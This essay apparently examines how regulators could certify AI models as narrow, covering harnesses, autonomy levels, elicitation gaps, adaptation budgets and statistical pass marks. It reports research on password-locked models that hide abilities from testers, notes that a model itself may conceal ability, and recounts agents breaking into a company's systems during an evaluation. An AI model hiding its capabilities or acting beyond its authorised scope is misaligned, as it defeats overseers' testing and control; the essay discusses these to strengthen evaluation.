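A specialised harness does not always help. METR (2026) compared its own simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models, and found no improvement in the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues conclude from a public leaderboard of agents that in some cases the harness matters nearly as much as the model. A tester can't know in advance how much the harness will matter for an applicant's model, so testing with one harness is not enough. Finding a better harness is part of elicitation,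 the work of drawing out a model's best performance.

ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models because it gives every model the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant for a certificate, since an owner who wants a capable agent will use the best harness available. Even that score covers a limited kind of agency, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize accepts that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

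### Autonomy certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose certificates for agents rather than models. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator (level 1), collaborator (level 2), consultant (level 3), approver (level 4) and observer (level 5).

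In a hypothetical example, an agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy, and the user always asks for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked. At level 4, the agent plans and writes the report but stops for passwords and approvals. At level 5, the agent does everything, and the user can only read its activity logs or switch it off.

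An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. A government agency, non-profit or company would check the claim with private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer changed the tools or the environment, the agent would need a new certificate, though minor updates could get a faster review.

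Feng and colleagues also propose a test called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate, the tester rates it level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives it approvals in the next round and more substantial help in later ones, until it succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed to reach the required rate. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, endorses measuring how much user involvement an agent requests as well as its score.

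Knowing a system's level of autonomy would help a hospital decide how closely to supervise it. It is less useful for deciding whether a developer may exceed a training cap, because a low level may reflect only how the developer set up the harness. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents, one that can earn money by itself and one that needs a user's approval first. The second has a lower level of autonomy, but if the user can approve with one click, the two are about equally risky.

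### Certifying the model or the system

A certificate for the system alone would be easy to evade. A developer could put a general model in a harness that allowed only chemistry questions and required approval for every step, obtain the certificate, and then use the model in another harness. If the developer had published the model's parameters, anyone could use it in another harness.

Certifying only the model leaves the opposite gap. A narrow model may be unable to act, but an ordinary search program can call it thousands of times and send the best result to a machine. Together they pursue a goal, though neither does so alone. Self-driving cars would also be hard to certify this way, because whether they are safe to exempt depends on the sensors, controls and human oversight around the model.

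The sensible arrangement is to require both a model certificate and a system certificate. The exemption from the training cap should depend on the model certificate, because training produces the model and somebody can write a new harness for it later. Testers would run the model in the strongest harnesses they can build and look for agentic ability outside the declared field. Permission to use the model would depend on a system certificate like the one Feng and colleagues propose, and adding a new tool would require a new review.

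A powerful harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. For example, a harness with a good search program might solve a maze with almost any model inside. The tester should therefore run the same harness with an untrained copy of the candidate and credit the candidate only with its improvement over that result.

### Three cases

A structure predictor such as AlphaFold 3 pursues no goal, so it is not an agent on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, and METR's tasks do not apply to it. A tester who uses MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has to apply it to outcomes outside the model's own output. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect, and predicting a protein's shape doesn't change the protein. But if the tester records whether each prediction is accurate, a good predictor will look strongly directed towards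 accuracy.

Code inspection is more useful for the systems people build around such a model. A drug company might connect the predictor to a program that varies a drug molecule, keeps the versions with the best predicted binding, and orders them from a synthesis machine. The model's certificate could remain valid because the model has not changed, but the company would need a system certificate for the whole arrangement.

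AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. An inspector could read its code to confirm that it can only make legal moves. It should score very highly on goal-directedness towards winning, if anyone could calculate this for a game as large as Go. Its developer declared winning as its goal, so a high score would be no reason to refuse a certificate.

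To be informative, a test of AlphaGo would have to be outside Go. A tester could connect it to the cliff grid through an adapter, give it a fixed number of practice games and compare it with untrained copies. If AlphaGo learned to steer towards the corner and the untrained copies did not, it would have some ability to plan that is not specific to Go. As with Evo 2, a score near zero would be weaker evidence. An agent trained on hundreds of different games should get far more of this testing than one trained on a single game.

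The laboratory planner is the hardest of the three. Imagine a system that reads the literature on catalysts, designs experiments, orders chemicals and sends instructions to laboratory robots. It acts in the physical world and has to balance many subgoals, so its profile would be close to the self-driving car's, except possibly in generality. All the methods apply to it:

- **Task length.** The tester gives the planner METR's software tasks as well as chemistry tasks. A planner confined to chemistry should fail nearly all the software tasks, while one built on a general language model might complete tasks that take people hours.
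- **Code inspection.** The inspector checks whether the planner can run any code it writes and whether it can order chemicals without a person's approval.
- **Assisted evaluation.** The tester withholds help and records the least involvement with which the planner still completes an experiment.
- **Goal-directedness.** In a small simulated laboratory, the tester checks whether the planner steers towards outcomes nobody assigned, such as acquiring more chemicals than the experiment needs.

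Most developers would probably build such a planner on a general language model, and that model would fail to qualify however tightly they restricted the laboratory software. To qualify, a developer would have to train a planner on laboratory data alone, or have ordinary scheduling software call several narrow models. Each narrow model could then have its own certificate, but the complete system would also need one.

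The tester would also have to contain the planner, because agents have reached real systems during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, which led OpenAI to build a new test of whether models stay within their authorised scope. Testers therefore need simulated equipment, an environment with no route to outside networks and no working passwords, and monitoring that the agent cannot alter.

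## Elicitation and the abilities a first test misses

A model that fails a test may still have the ability, because the tester may not have found the right way to elicit it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model could do with better elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but never upper bounds. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached the best a model can do.

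The CyberSecEval 2 benchmark tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw, and the model exploited 5% of them. A later project, Naptime, put the same model in a new harness, where it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had certified the model as harmless based on the first result would have been badly wrong.

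Certifying a model as narrow means claiming an upper limit on its ability in every field except one, so the objection, taken strictly, rules out the whole exemption. Barnett and Thiergart work at MIRI, whose draft agreement promises carve-outs for narrow models, so people drafting such treaties have reason to take the objection seriously.

### The inability argument

The usual reply is that a serious but failed attempt to elicit an ability is still evidence that the model lacks it, and that this evidence is stronger the harder the testers tried. Developers can make this reply in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does so for cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, which is that the system cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. It contrasts this with a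 control argument, which is only that the system cannot do it while the safeguards are in place. Developers could make at best a control argument for a general model in a harness that allows only chemistry questions, so their argument could not support a model certificate.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard steps of an inability argument. A red team, whose testers act as attackers, works out how someone could cause harm with the unrestricted model. The team then designs proxy tasks that the model would need to be able to do to carry out those plans. The model must fail these tasks even after the testers have fine-tuned it to succeed. The argument also assumes three things that the test cannot show: that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, that the model will remain incapable as people modify it, and that the red team is about as good as real users at finding harmful strategies.

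For a narrow exemption, the proxy tasks would be ones outside the declared field, such as sorting contracts or writing code. Goemans and colleagues also require the developer to explain why the evaluation is sufficient evidence and to list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For a genomic model, an obvious defeater is that the testers may have encoded the contracts badly.

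Better elicitation reduces the number of general models mistaken for narrow ones. Suppose that one applicant in five is general and that narrow models always fail the tasks outside their domain. If the testers' methods expose half of the general models, about 11% of the applicants that fail every task are general. If the methods expose 95% of them, the figure is about 1%. An authority can estimate the exposure rate by testing its methods on positive controls, which are models it knows have the ability.

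Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this reply for misuse by people. Evaluators there only have to find the abilities that attackers could find, which is possible in principle if they have better access or more skill than the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short. They are more pessimistic about systems that act for themselves, because such a system might use abilities that no human tester discovered. This concern matters little for a protein model that pursues no goal, but it makes the claim that a model lacks agency harder to support than the claim that nobody can cheaply broaden it.

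The inability argument may also suit narrow models better than the frontier models it was designed for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on it but later ones won't, because the most advanced systems will eventually have the dangerous abilities. There is no reason to expect a weather model to gain the ability to write software as its forecasts improve.

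### Prompts, tools and harnesses

Testers can start with methods that take few resources and move on to ones that take more. The simplest is to reword the prompt (the input that poses the task) or add worked examples to it. A tester can then give the model tools and a better harness, allow it more computation for each answer, and finally fine-tune it.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared such methods on a single scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C and given a tool gets a score that would take computation C′ to reach without the tool, the gain is C′/C. For example, the 6.7-billion-parameter Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation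 to train, so the gain was more than 20.

| Method | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Language understanding | More than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Facts, arithmetic and dates | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
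| Agent harness (LATS) | Programming | More than 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Mathematics | More than 67 | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Following instructions | More than 3,900 | 0.31% | Unchanged |

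Gains of this size undermine compute caps as well as careless tests. A model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, given a gain equivalent to a twentyfold increase in training compute, would do as well on that benchmark as one trained with 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaties' limit.

The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues calculated them from other researchers' published results and ran no experiments. They also apply only to particular benchmarks. InstructGPT, for example, improved enormously at following instructions but not at all on many other language tests. The methods are old, and current language models often reason step by step without being asked, so testers should not expect the same gains today. Harnesses still matter a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC games showed.

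Most of these methods also need a model that reads text. GraphCast, for example, can't be prompted to think step by step. Evo 2 can use examples, but a tester who gave it only one example on the bit-string puzzles would have found almost no ability to solve them.

### More computation per answer

A language model that works on a problem for longer uses more tokens, and most tests limit how many it may use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the abilities that tests miss because of these limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six language models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. The researchers allowed each model up to 30 million tokens per attempt and had it summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up. They also let it submit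 up to 999 answers, and in half the runs they told it whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
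| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The gains from the higher limit also varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, raising the limit more than 600-fold did almost nothing, which a tester could easily mistake for a ceiling on the models' medical ability, yet letting the models answer again added 14 points. McFadyen and colleagues attribute a weak gain to their procedure and do not rule out larger gains with a different one.

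However, a model that is allowed repeated answers can succeed by guessing. If a tester asks a model to sort contracts into ten types and says "wrong" after each mistake, a model that knows nothing can get every contract right by its tenth guess. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They also counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, and success rates fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last answer. Counting any correct answer is the right way to find out whether an ability exists, provided that untrained copies of the model get the same number of guesses.

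Token limits distort measurements of agents most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity set were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. For current frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14. The number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. To show that a model cannot do a day's work outside its field, an authority has to allow enough tokens for a task of that length.

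AISI recommends plotting the score against the computation allowed. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the score rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. A certification body could adopt this as a minimum standard and reject a failure as evidence of inability until the curve has flattened. A flat curve for one method would not be enough, as the HealthBench result shows.

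The test report has to include these details of the elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a claim about a model's capabilities that omits them as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". If a certificate recorded only a score of zero, a later reviewer couldn't tell whether the testers had spent an hour or a year trying to elicit the ability.

### Recovering a hidden ability by fine-tuning

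Fine-tuning works on almost any trained network, whatever its inputs, so most evidence about scientific models will have to come from it. The inability argument depends on fine-tuning reliably bringing out what a model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this assumption in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

Researchers trained 7-billion-parameter language models to answer well when the input contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried different methods of recovering the full ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the ability each method missed. The experiment is relevant to certification because a developer, or a model itself, may conceal ability from testers.

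The researchers needed very few good demonstrations (worked solutions to copy) to recover most of a model's hidden performance through fine-tuning. One was often enough for programming and mathematics, where the answers are long, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one locked subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked were much less effective.

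The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the researchers used answers from a mediocre model, performance often stayed well below the locked model's full ability, however many they supplied. They also tried reinforcement learning, with a score for each answer as the only reward. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model's visible answers were so poor that there was rarely a good one to reinforce.

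The locks might have been easy to undo because the researchers had added them to finished models. To test this, the researchers trained some very small networks from scratch with the lock already in the training data. These networks took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small.

For a model trained only on domain data, the results support a first check that needs little data. If a protein model had learned to classify contracts but didn't show it, a few hundred correctly labelled contracts would probably reveal this, assuming a suitable adapter. Good demonstrations are easy to get. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers cannot write demonstrations of abilities beyond any human's, but testers checking for narrowness are mainly looking for ordinary competence in other fields, and people have already produced plenty of contracts, programs and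 essays. Reinforcement learning would be a poor substitute, because if a model outputs random symbols when asked for an essay, the tester has nothing to reward.

The evidence has two gaps. All the large models in the study had learned from general text, so fine-tuning only had to redirect skills they already used elsewhere. Greenblatt and colleagues also limit their conclusions to abilities that some prompt could bring out. They exclude long fine-tuning runs that teach a model something new, which are the larger risk for a specialised model.

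### Teaching what the training data left out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied how hard it is to teach a model a subject its developers kept out of its training data. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology text that could also help someone make weapons. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one in other subjects but knew much less of the missing material. The researchers measured this knowledge with harmless questions on related topics.

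The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in 10,000 steps that took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models remained resistant to learning the missing material throughout. When developers instead train a finished model to suppress what it knows, several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo the suppression. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text also weakened the suppression method the researchers tested, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Adding knowledge to a model seems much harder than uncovering knowledge it already has.

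However, the filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the input. The filter had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason, so anyone with a search tool could supply the missing facts. No combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

A model trained only on protein sequences is an extreme case of filtering, since its training data leaves out language as well as every other subject. It could not use a passage on contract law, and fine-tuning would have to teach it to read before it could learn any law. The results are therefore encouraging for scientific models, but much less so for a company that filters ordinary text down to medicine and asks for an exemption. Medical text still teaches a model English, arithmetic and how to follow an argument, so the company's model could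 probably use a law textbook as readily as the filtered models used biology papers. An authority should treat it as a general model with gaps in its knowledge.

The study also covers only a small amount of fine-tuning. The 305 million tokens were about 0.055% of what the models had trained on. This was more fine-tuning than in any comparable study O'Brien and colleagues found, but an owner could reach 1% by running the same two chips for 13 days. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would still resist after that much fine-tuning.

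### An adaptation budget

With unlimited effort, testers could teach almost any large network almost anything. An authority therefore has to set an adaptation budget, which limits the data, computation and labour testers may use to adapt a model before judging it. If the model remains narrow, the authority can conclude only that skilled testers did not broaden it within that budget.

One per cent of the original training computation is a reasonable starting point for elicitation. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than that, and sometimes less than 0.01%. A few methods used more, such as training a small model on a larger one's explanations (about 2.5%) and training on cleaned scientific text (about 10%).

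Take a model with 10 billion parameters trained with 10^24 FLOP. By the rule of six operations for each parameter and token, it learned from about 17 trillion tokens. One per cent of the computation is 10^22 FLOP, enough for about 170 billion new tokens. The testers could spend it in stages:

1. They try 20 outside fields with 0.01% each, or 10^20 FLOP. This pays for 1.7 billion tokens per field, more than five times what O'Brien and colleagues used, and takes 0.2% in total.
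2. They put the remaining 0.8% into the fields where the model improved most over its untrained copies.
3. They plot skill against the computation spent, as AISI does for tokens. If the curve is still rising at 1%, they report the result as a lower bound.

Running the tests also takes computation, but usually less. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so 1,000 tasks at 10 million tokens each would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of the budget. Severely limiting tokens would therefore save an authority very little computation.

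For this model, the budget equals the level below which the book-site treaty requires no approval, so the testers could do as much fine-tuning as the owner could in a single unmonitored run. But for a smaller model trained with 10^23 FLOP, 1% is only 10^21 FLOP, and its owner could do ten times as much fine-tuning as the testers without approval. The budget should therefore be 1% of the training computation or the unmonitored limit, whichever is larger.

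A budget of 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a weak general model from scratch. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the same rule, little more than twice the budget, and it was competent enough to serve as a baseline on general knowledge tests. If testers spent the whole budget on general text, almost any network of suitable design would become somewhat general, and a strict authority would refuse every applicant. It is therefore essential to compare the candidate with an untrained copy that starts from random numbers and gets the same training. If the candidate ends up far ahead, the exempted training run has helped to produce a general model, but if it ends up no better than the copy, its owner has gained nothing that the treaty does not already let anyone build.

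For Evo 2's largest version, 1% of the training compute is 2.25 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train on about 94 billion nucleotides. At four nucleotides per character, that encodes around 23 billion characters of English, almost as much as Hernandez and colleagues used to train their language models before training them on Python. The testers would therefore have enough compute to find out whether a DNA model can learn to read English.

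Computation is also the easiest part of the budget to specify. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% because somebody designed a better harness, which took thought but very little computation. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate the cost of that labour. A budget should also state how many people may work on the model, for how long and with what experience. Otherwise a testing company could run 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning with badly chosen settings and truthfully report that it had failed to elicit the ability.

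### Putting a number on "easily"

A tester could use an adaptation budget to apply the words "easily be modified" in the first summary of the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed. Under the 1% rule, a modification would be easy if a competent team could make it with no more than a hundredth of the computation that went into the model. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses almost the same wording, but the system must exhibit, or be easy to modify to exhibit, all of the listed characteristics.

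A percentage is simple to calculate, but the difficulty of a modification depends on who is making it. Fine-tuning with 10^22 FLOP would be very hard for a hospital but easy for a large AI company. Some developers already match their elicitation to the people they are worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one developer's policy, which says that the resources used for elicitation should match those available to people who might misuse the model. The review gives this part of the policy 75% and notes that the developer could specify what those resources are and how much compute goes into fine-tuning.

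For an exemption, the relevant people are everyone who can get a copy of the model. They are mostly the developer's own staff if it keeps the parameters secure and the certificate forbids further training, but they include every well-funded laboratory and government if it publishes the parameters. Barnett and Thiergart observe that publication removes most of the testers' advantage, since attackers can also fine-tune the model. An authority could reasonably require a budget of several per cent for any model whose developer plans to publish it, or whose security the inspectors don't trust.

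## Setting pass-fail thresholds

Once the testers have used up the adaptation budget, the authority applies a pass mark to turn their scores into a decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on such a threshold while they design the test, because disagreement does much less damage then than after the results are in. An authority that set the pass mark after seeing the scores would also find it hard to choose one that a popular medical model narrowly failed.

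*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit. A compute threshold limits the FLOP used in training, a capability threshold limits what a model can do, and a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Risk matters most, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI, so the paper recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when they judge a model. The pass mark for a narrow exemption is a capability threshold that applies in every field except the declared one.

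Other industries set very low risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Tests of AI models cannot show that a risk is anywhere near this low.

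### What each form of pass mark rewards

| Pass mark | Example | What it rewards | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Solves fewer than 3% of programming tasks | Low skill outside the field, whatever the reason | The number stays fixed, but better elicitation raises the scores of models that have already passed |
| Comparison with a named older general model | Does worse than GPT-2 in every outside field | Staying below an ability the public already has | Slowly, if testers rerun both models with each new method |
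| Limit on transfer | Learns contract law little faster than an untrained copy | Training that helps only in the declared field | Slowly, because new training methods help both copies |
| Veto on any one test | Stays under the limit in each of 20 fields | Having no outside ability at all | Becomes stricter with every test added |
| Weighted total | Averages under 10% across 20 fields | Concentrating outside ability in a few fields | The weights go out of date as some fields become more dangerous |

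An absolute score is the easiest threshold to state and check, but the rule has to specify who is using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that companies often leave unclear whether their thresholds apply to a model used by a novice or an expert.

Comparing the applicant with an older model corrects for some faults in the test. For example, if the tasks are too easy, both models score higher. But the testers must put equal effort into both models. *Frontier Lag* reports METR's finding that, on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. Testers who worked hard on GPT-2 and carelessly on the applicant could therefore make almost any model look narrow. A rule that a model may do "no better than GPT-2" would also certify GPT-2 itself as narrow, although it is a weak generalist.

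The authority should also name one reference model and never replace it. European transport rules require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, a principle called GAMAB from its French initials. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this with AI companies' practice of measuring a new model's risk against a baseline. These baselines differ between companies and shift over time, so the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. The comparison works well in transport because existing systems tend to get safer, but existing AI models get more capable, so the same rule permits more each year. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this a slippery slope, particularly for models with published parameters, which nobody can withdraw.

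Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, deliberately use a moving baseline for AI that automates AI research. They measure progress, fit a trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. An authority could apply the same method to protein models and investigate any model whose ability outside biology had jumped. The method would be useful for flagging sudden jumps but poor as a pass-fail threshold, because it would never flag a steady rise.

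A limit on transfer suits models that do not use language, but expressing that limit as a ratio can mislead. Koessler and colleagues similarly want increases in risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The authority should therefore limit a model's final skill as well as its advantage over an untrained copy.

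The choice between a veto and a weighted total depends on whether a good result in one field may make up for a bad result in another. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's draft method for certifying healthcare robots, does not allow such trade-offs. A robot that navigates very well still cannot qualify to move patients if it is poor at detecting falls. In a test of narrowness, averaging can hide a strong capability outside the model's field. A chemistry model that solves every programming task and nothing in 19 other outside fields averages 5%, so it would pass a limit of 10%. Eide and Holt also object to adding up grades such as 1 to 4, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

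States that share a moratorium need to agree on the pass mark, whatever form it takes, or developers will apply wherever it is most lenient. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for companies, with a shared way of measuring it, and each company would be free to be stricter. The same arrangement would work between states.

### What a record of failures can prove

Suppose a model attempts n tasks outside its field and fails them all. If its true success rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

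p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model solves none of n independent tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n. A model with a higher success rate would have solved at least one task more than 95% of the time. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
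|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the formula to check how often software wrongly labels human writing as AI-written. A tester would need about three million failures in a row to support a claim of one in a million.

Passing a small test doesn't rule out a high failure rate. Eide and Holt ask for data from at least 20 complete patient transfers and point out that a perfect record on 20 would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. They allow no missed falls but require only 15 simulated falls, so the true miss rate could still be nearly one in five.

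A single success in 100 tasks weakens the claim by raising the upper bound from 3% to 4.7%, and the tester would need 157 tasks with only one success to get back below 3%. The authority should therefore decide in advance whether it requires a perfect record or a bound below some figure. The formula also assumes that a model cannot succeed by luck, so it suits tasks such as writing a working program better than four-option questions, where a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter right by guessing.

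The tasks must also be independent, and tasks that share a source often are not. Suppose 300 tasks come from 30 templates, ten from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. With the usual correction, they count as about 55 independent tasks, which raises the upper bound from 1% to about 5.5%.

Pooling results across fields can hide a model's ability in one of them. If a tester spreads 300 tasks evenly over 20 fields and the model fails them all, the overall success rate is below 1%. But each field had only 15 tasks, so the model could still succeed 18% of the time in any one of them. To support the same claim of "below 1%" for every field, the tester needs about 6,000 tasks.

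For agents, the number of attempts also matters. Testers often divide a long dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what testers can conclude when every attempt fails. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts.

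The difference comes from how quickly the risk grows. With k milestones, a small chance p of passing each, and B attempts, the chance of completing the task is roughly:

- B × p^k if every failure erases all progress
- (B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps its progress

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of completing four milestones if the agent must complete them all in one attempt, but multiplies it by 16 if progress carries over between attempts. An agent that can save files between attempts is closer to the second case, so a certificate that relies on the test record has to state what the harness saves. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent never has a better chance at a milestone in real use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

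### Equivalence testing and the burden of proof

A model tested through an adapter will usually score above zero, so the tester has to compare it with untrained copies. An ordinary statistical test assumes there is no difference unless the data make that implausible. With few tasks, the data are too noisy to show a difference, so nearly every applicant passes. A developer would therefore benefit from a small, careless test.

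Equivalence testing reverses the assumption. The authority chooses a margin, which is the largest advantage over the untrained copies that it will ignore. It assumes the candidate's advantage is at least that large and grants a certificate only if the data rule this out. The upper end of the confidence interval for the advantage (the range of values compatible with the data) must be below the margin. A full equivalence test also checks the lower end, but only the upper end matters for an exemption.

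Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. The candidate sorts 52% of contracts correctly and the untrained copies sort 50% correctly, so the measured advantage is 2 points.

| Tasks given to each | 95% upper limit on the advantage | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | No difference found, so the model passes | Not shown to be narrow |
| 2,000 | 4.6 points | No difference found, so the model passes | Passes |

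The developer now has a reason to want a large, precise test. Raman and colleagues describe a similar choice when developers measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A developer can require either the average effect or the upper end of its interval to be below the threshold. With 100 tasks, this candidate would pass under the first rule, because its estimate of 2 is below the threshold of 5, but not under the second. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample whenever the interval overlaps the threshold.

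Whoever has to overturn the starting assumption bears the burden of proof. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted already puts this burden on developers in one respect, since any AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A developer seeking an exemption wants permission to exceed a limit that applies to everyone else, so it seems fair that the developer should have to show that the model is narrow. A university laboratory might struggle to afford the tests, but the authority could pay for them without taking on the burden of proof.

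Equivalence testing protects against noise but not against poor elicitation. A test on two thousand badly encoded contracts would give a very precise score that did not reflect the model's capability.

### False passes, false fails and where to draw the line

Suppose 1,000 developers apply for certificates and 20 of their models are general. The test catches 90% of the general models and wrongly refuses 5% of the narrow ones.

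| | General models | Narrow models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Certified | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Suppose 1,000 models are tested, of which 20 are general and 980 are narrow, and the test wrongly passes 2 general models and wrongly fails 49 narrow ones. Then 49 of the 67 refusals (73%) are mistaken, although the test is right about 95% of the narrow models. This happens because narrow models outnumber general ones by 49 to 1. If 200 of the 1,000 were general and the error rates stayed the same, only 40 of 220 refusals would be mistaken, but 20 general models would pass. The mix of applicants also depends on the rule, because a lenient exemption will attract developers of general models who would otherwise not have applied.

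The authority can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. The table compares three hypothetical thresholds for the same test.

| Setting | General models caught | Narrow models refused | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 75% | 1% | 5 | 10 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 2 | 49 |
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 1 | 196 |

The best setting depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. Going from the lenient setting to the middle one prevents 3 false passes but adds 39 false fails, so it is worthwhile if a false pass is more than 13 times as bad as a false fail. Going from middle to strict prevents one more false pass but adds 147 false fails, so a false pass would have to be more than 147 times as bad.

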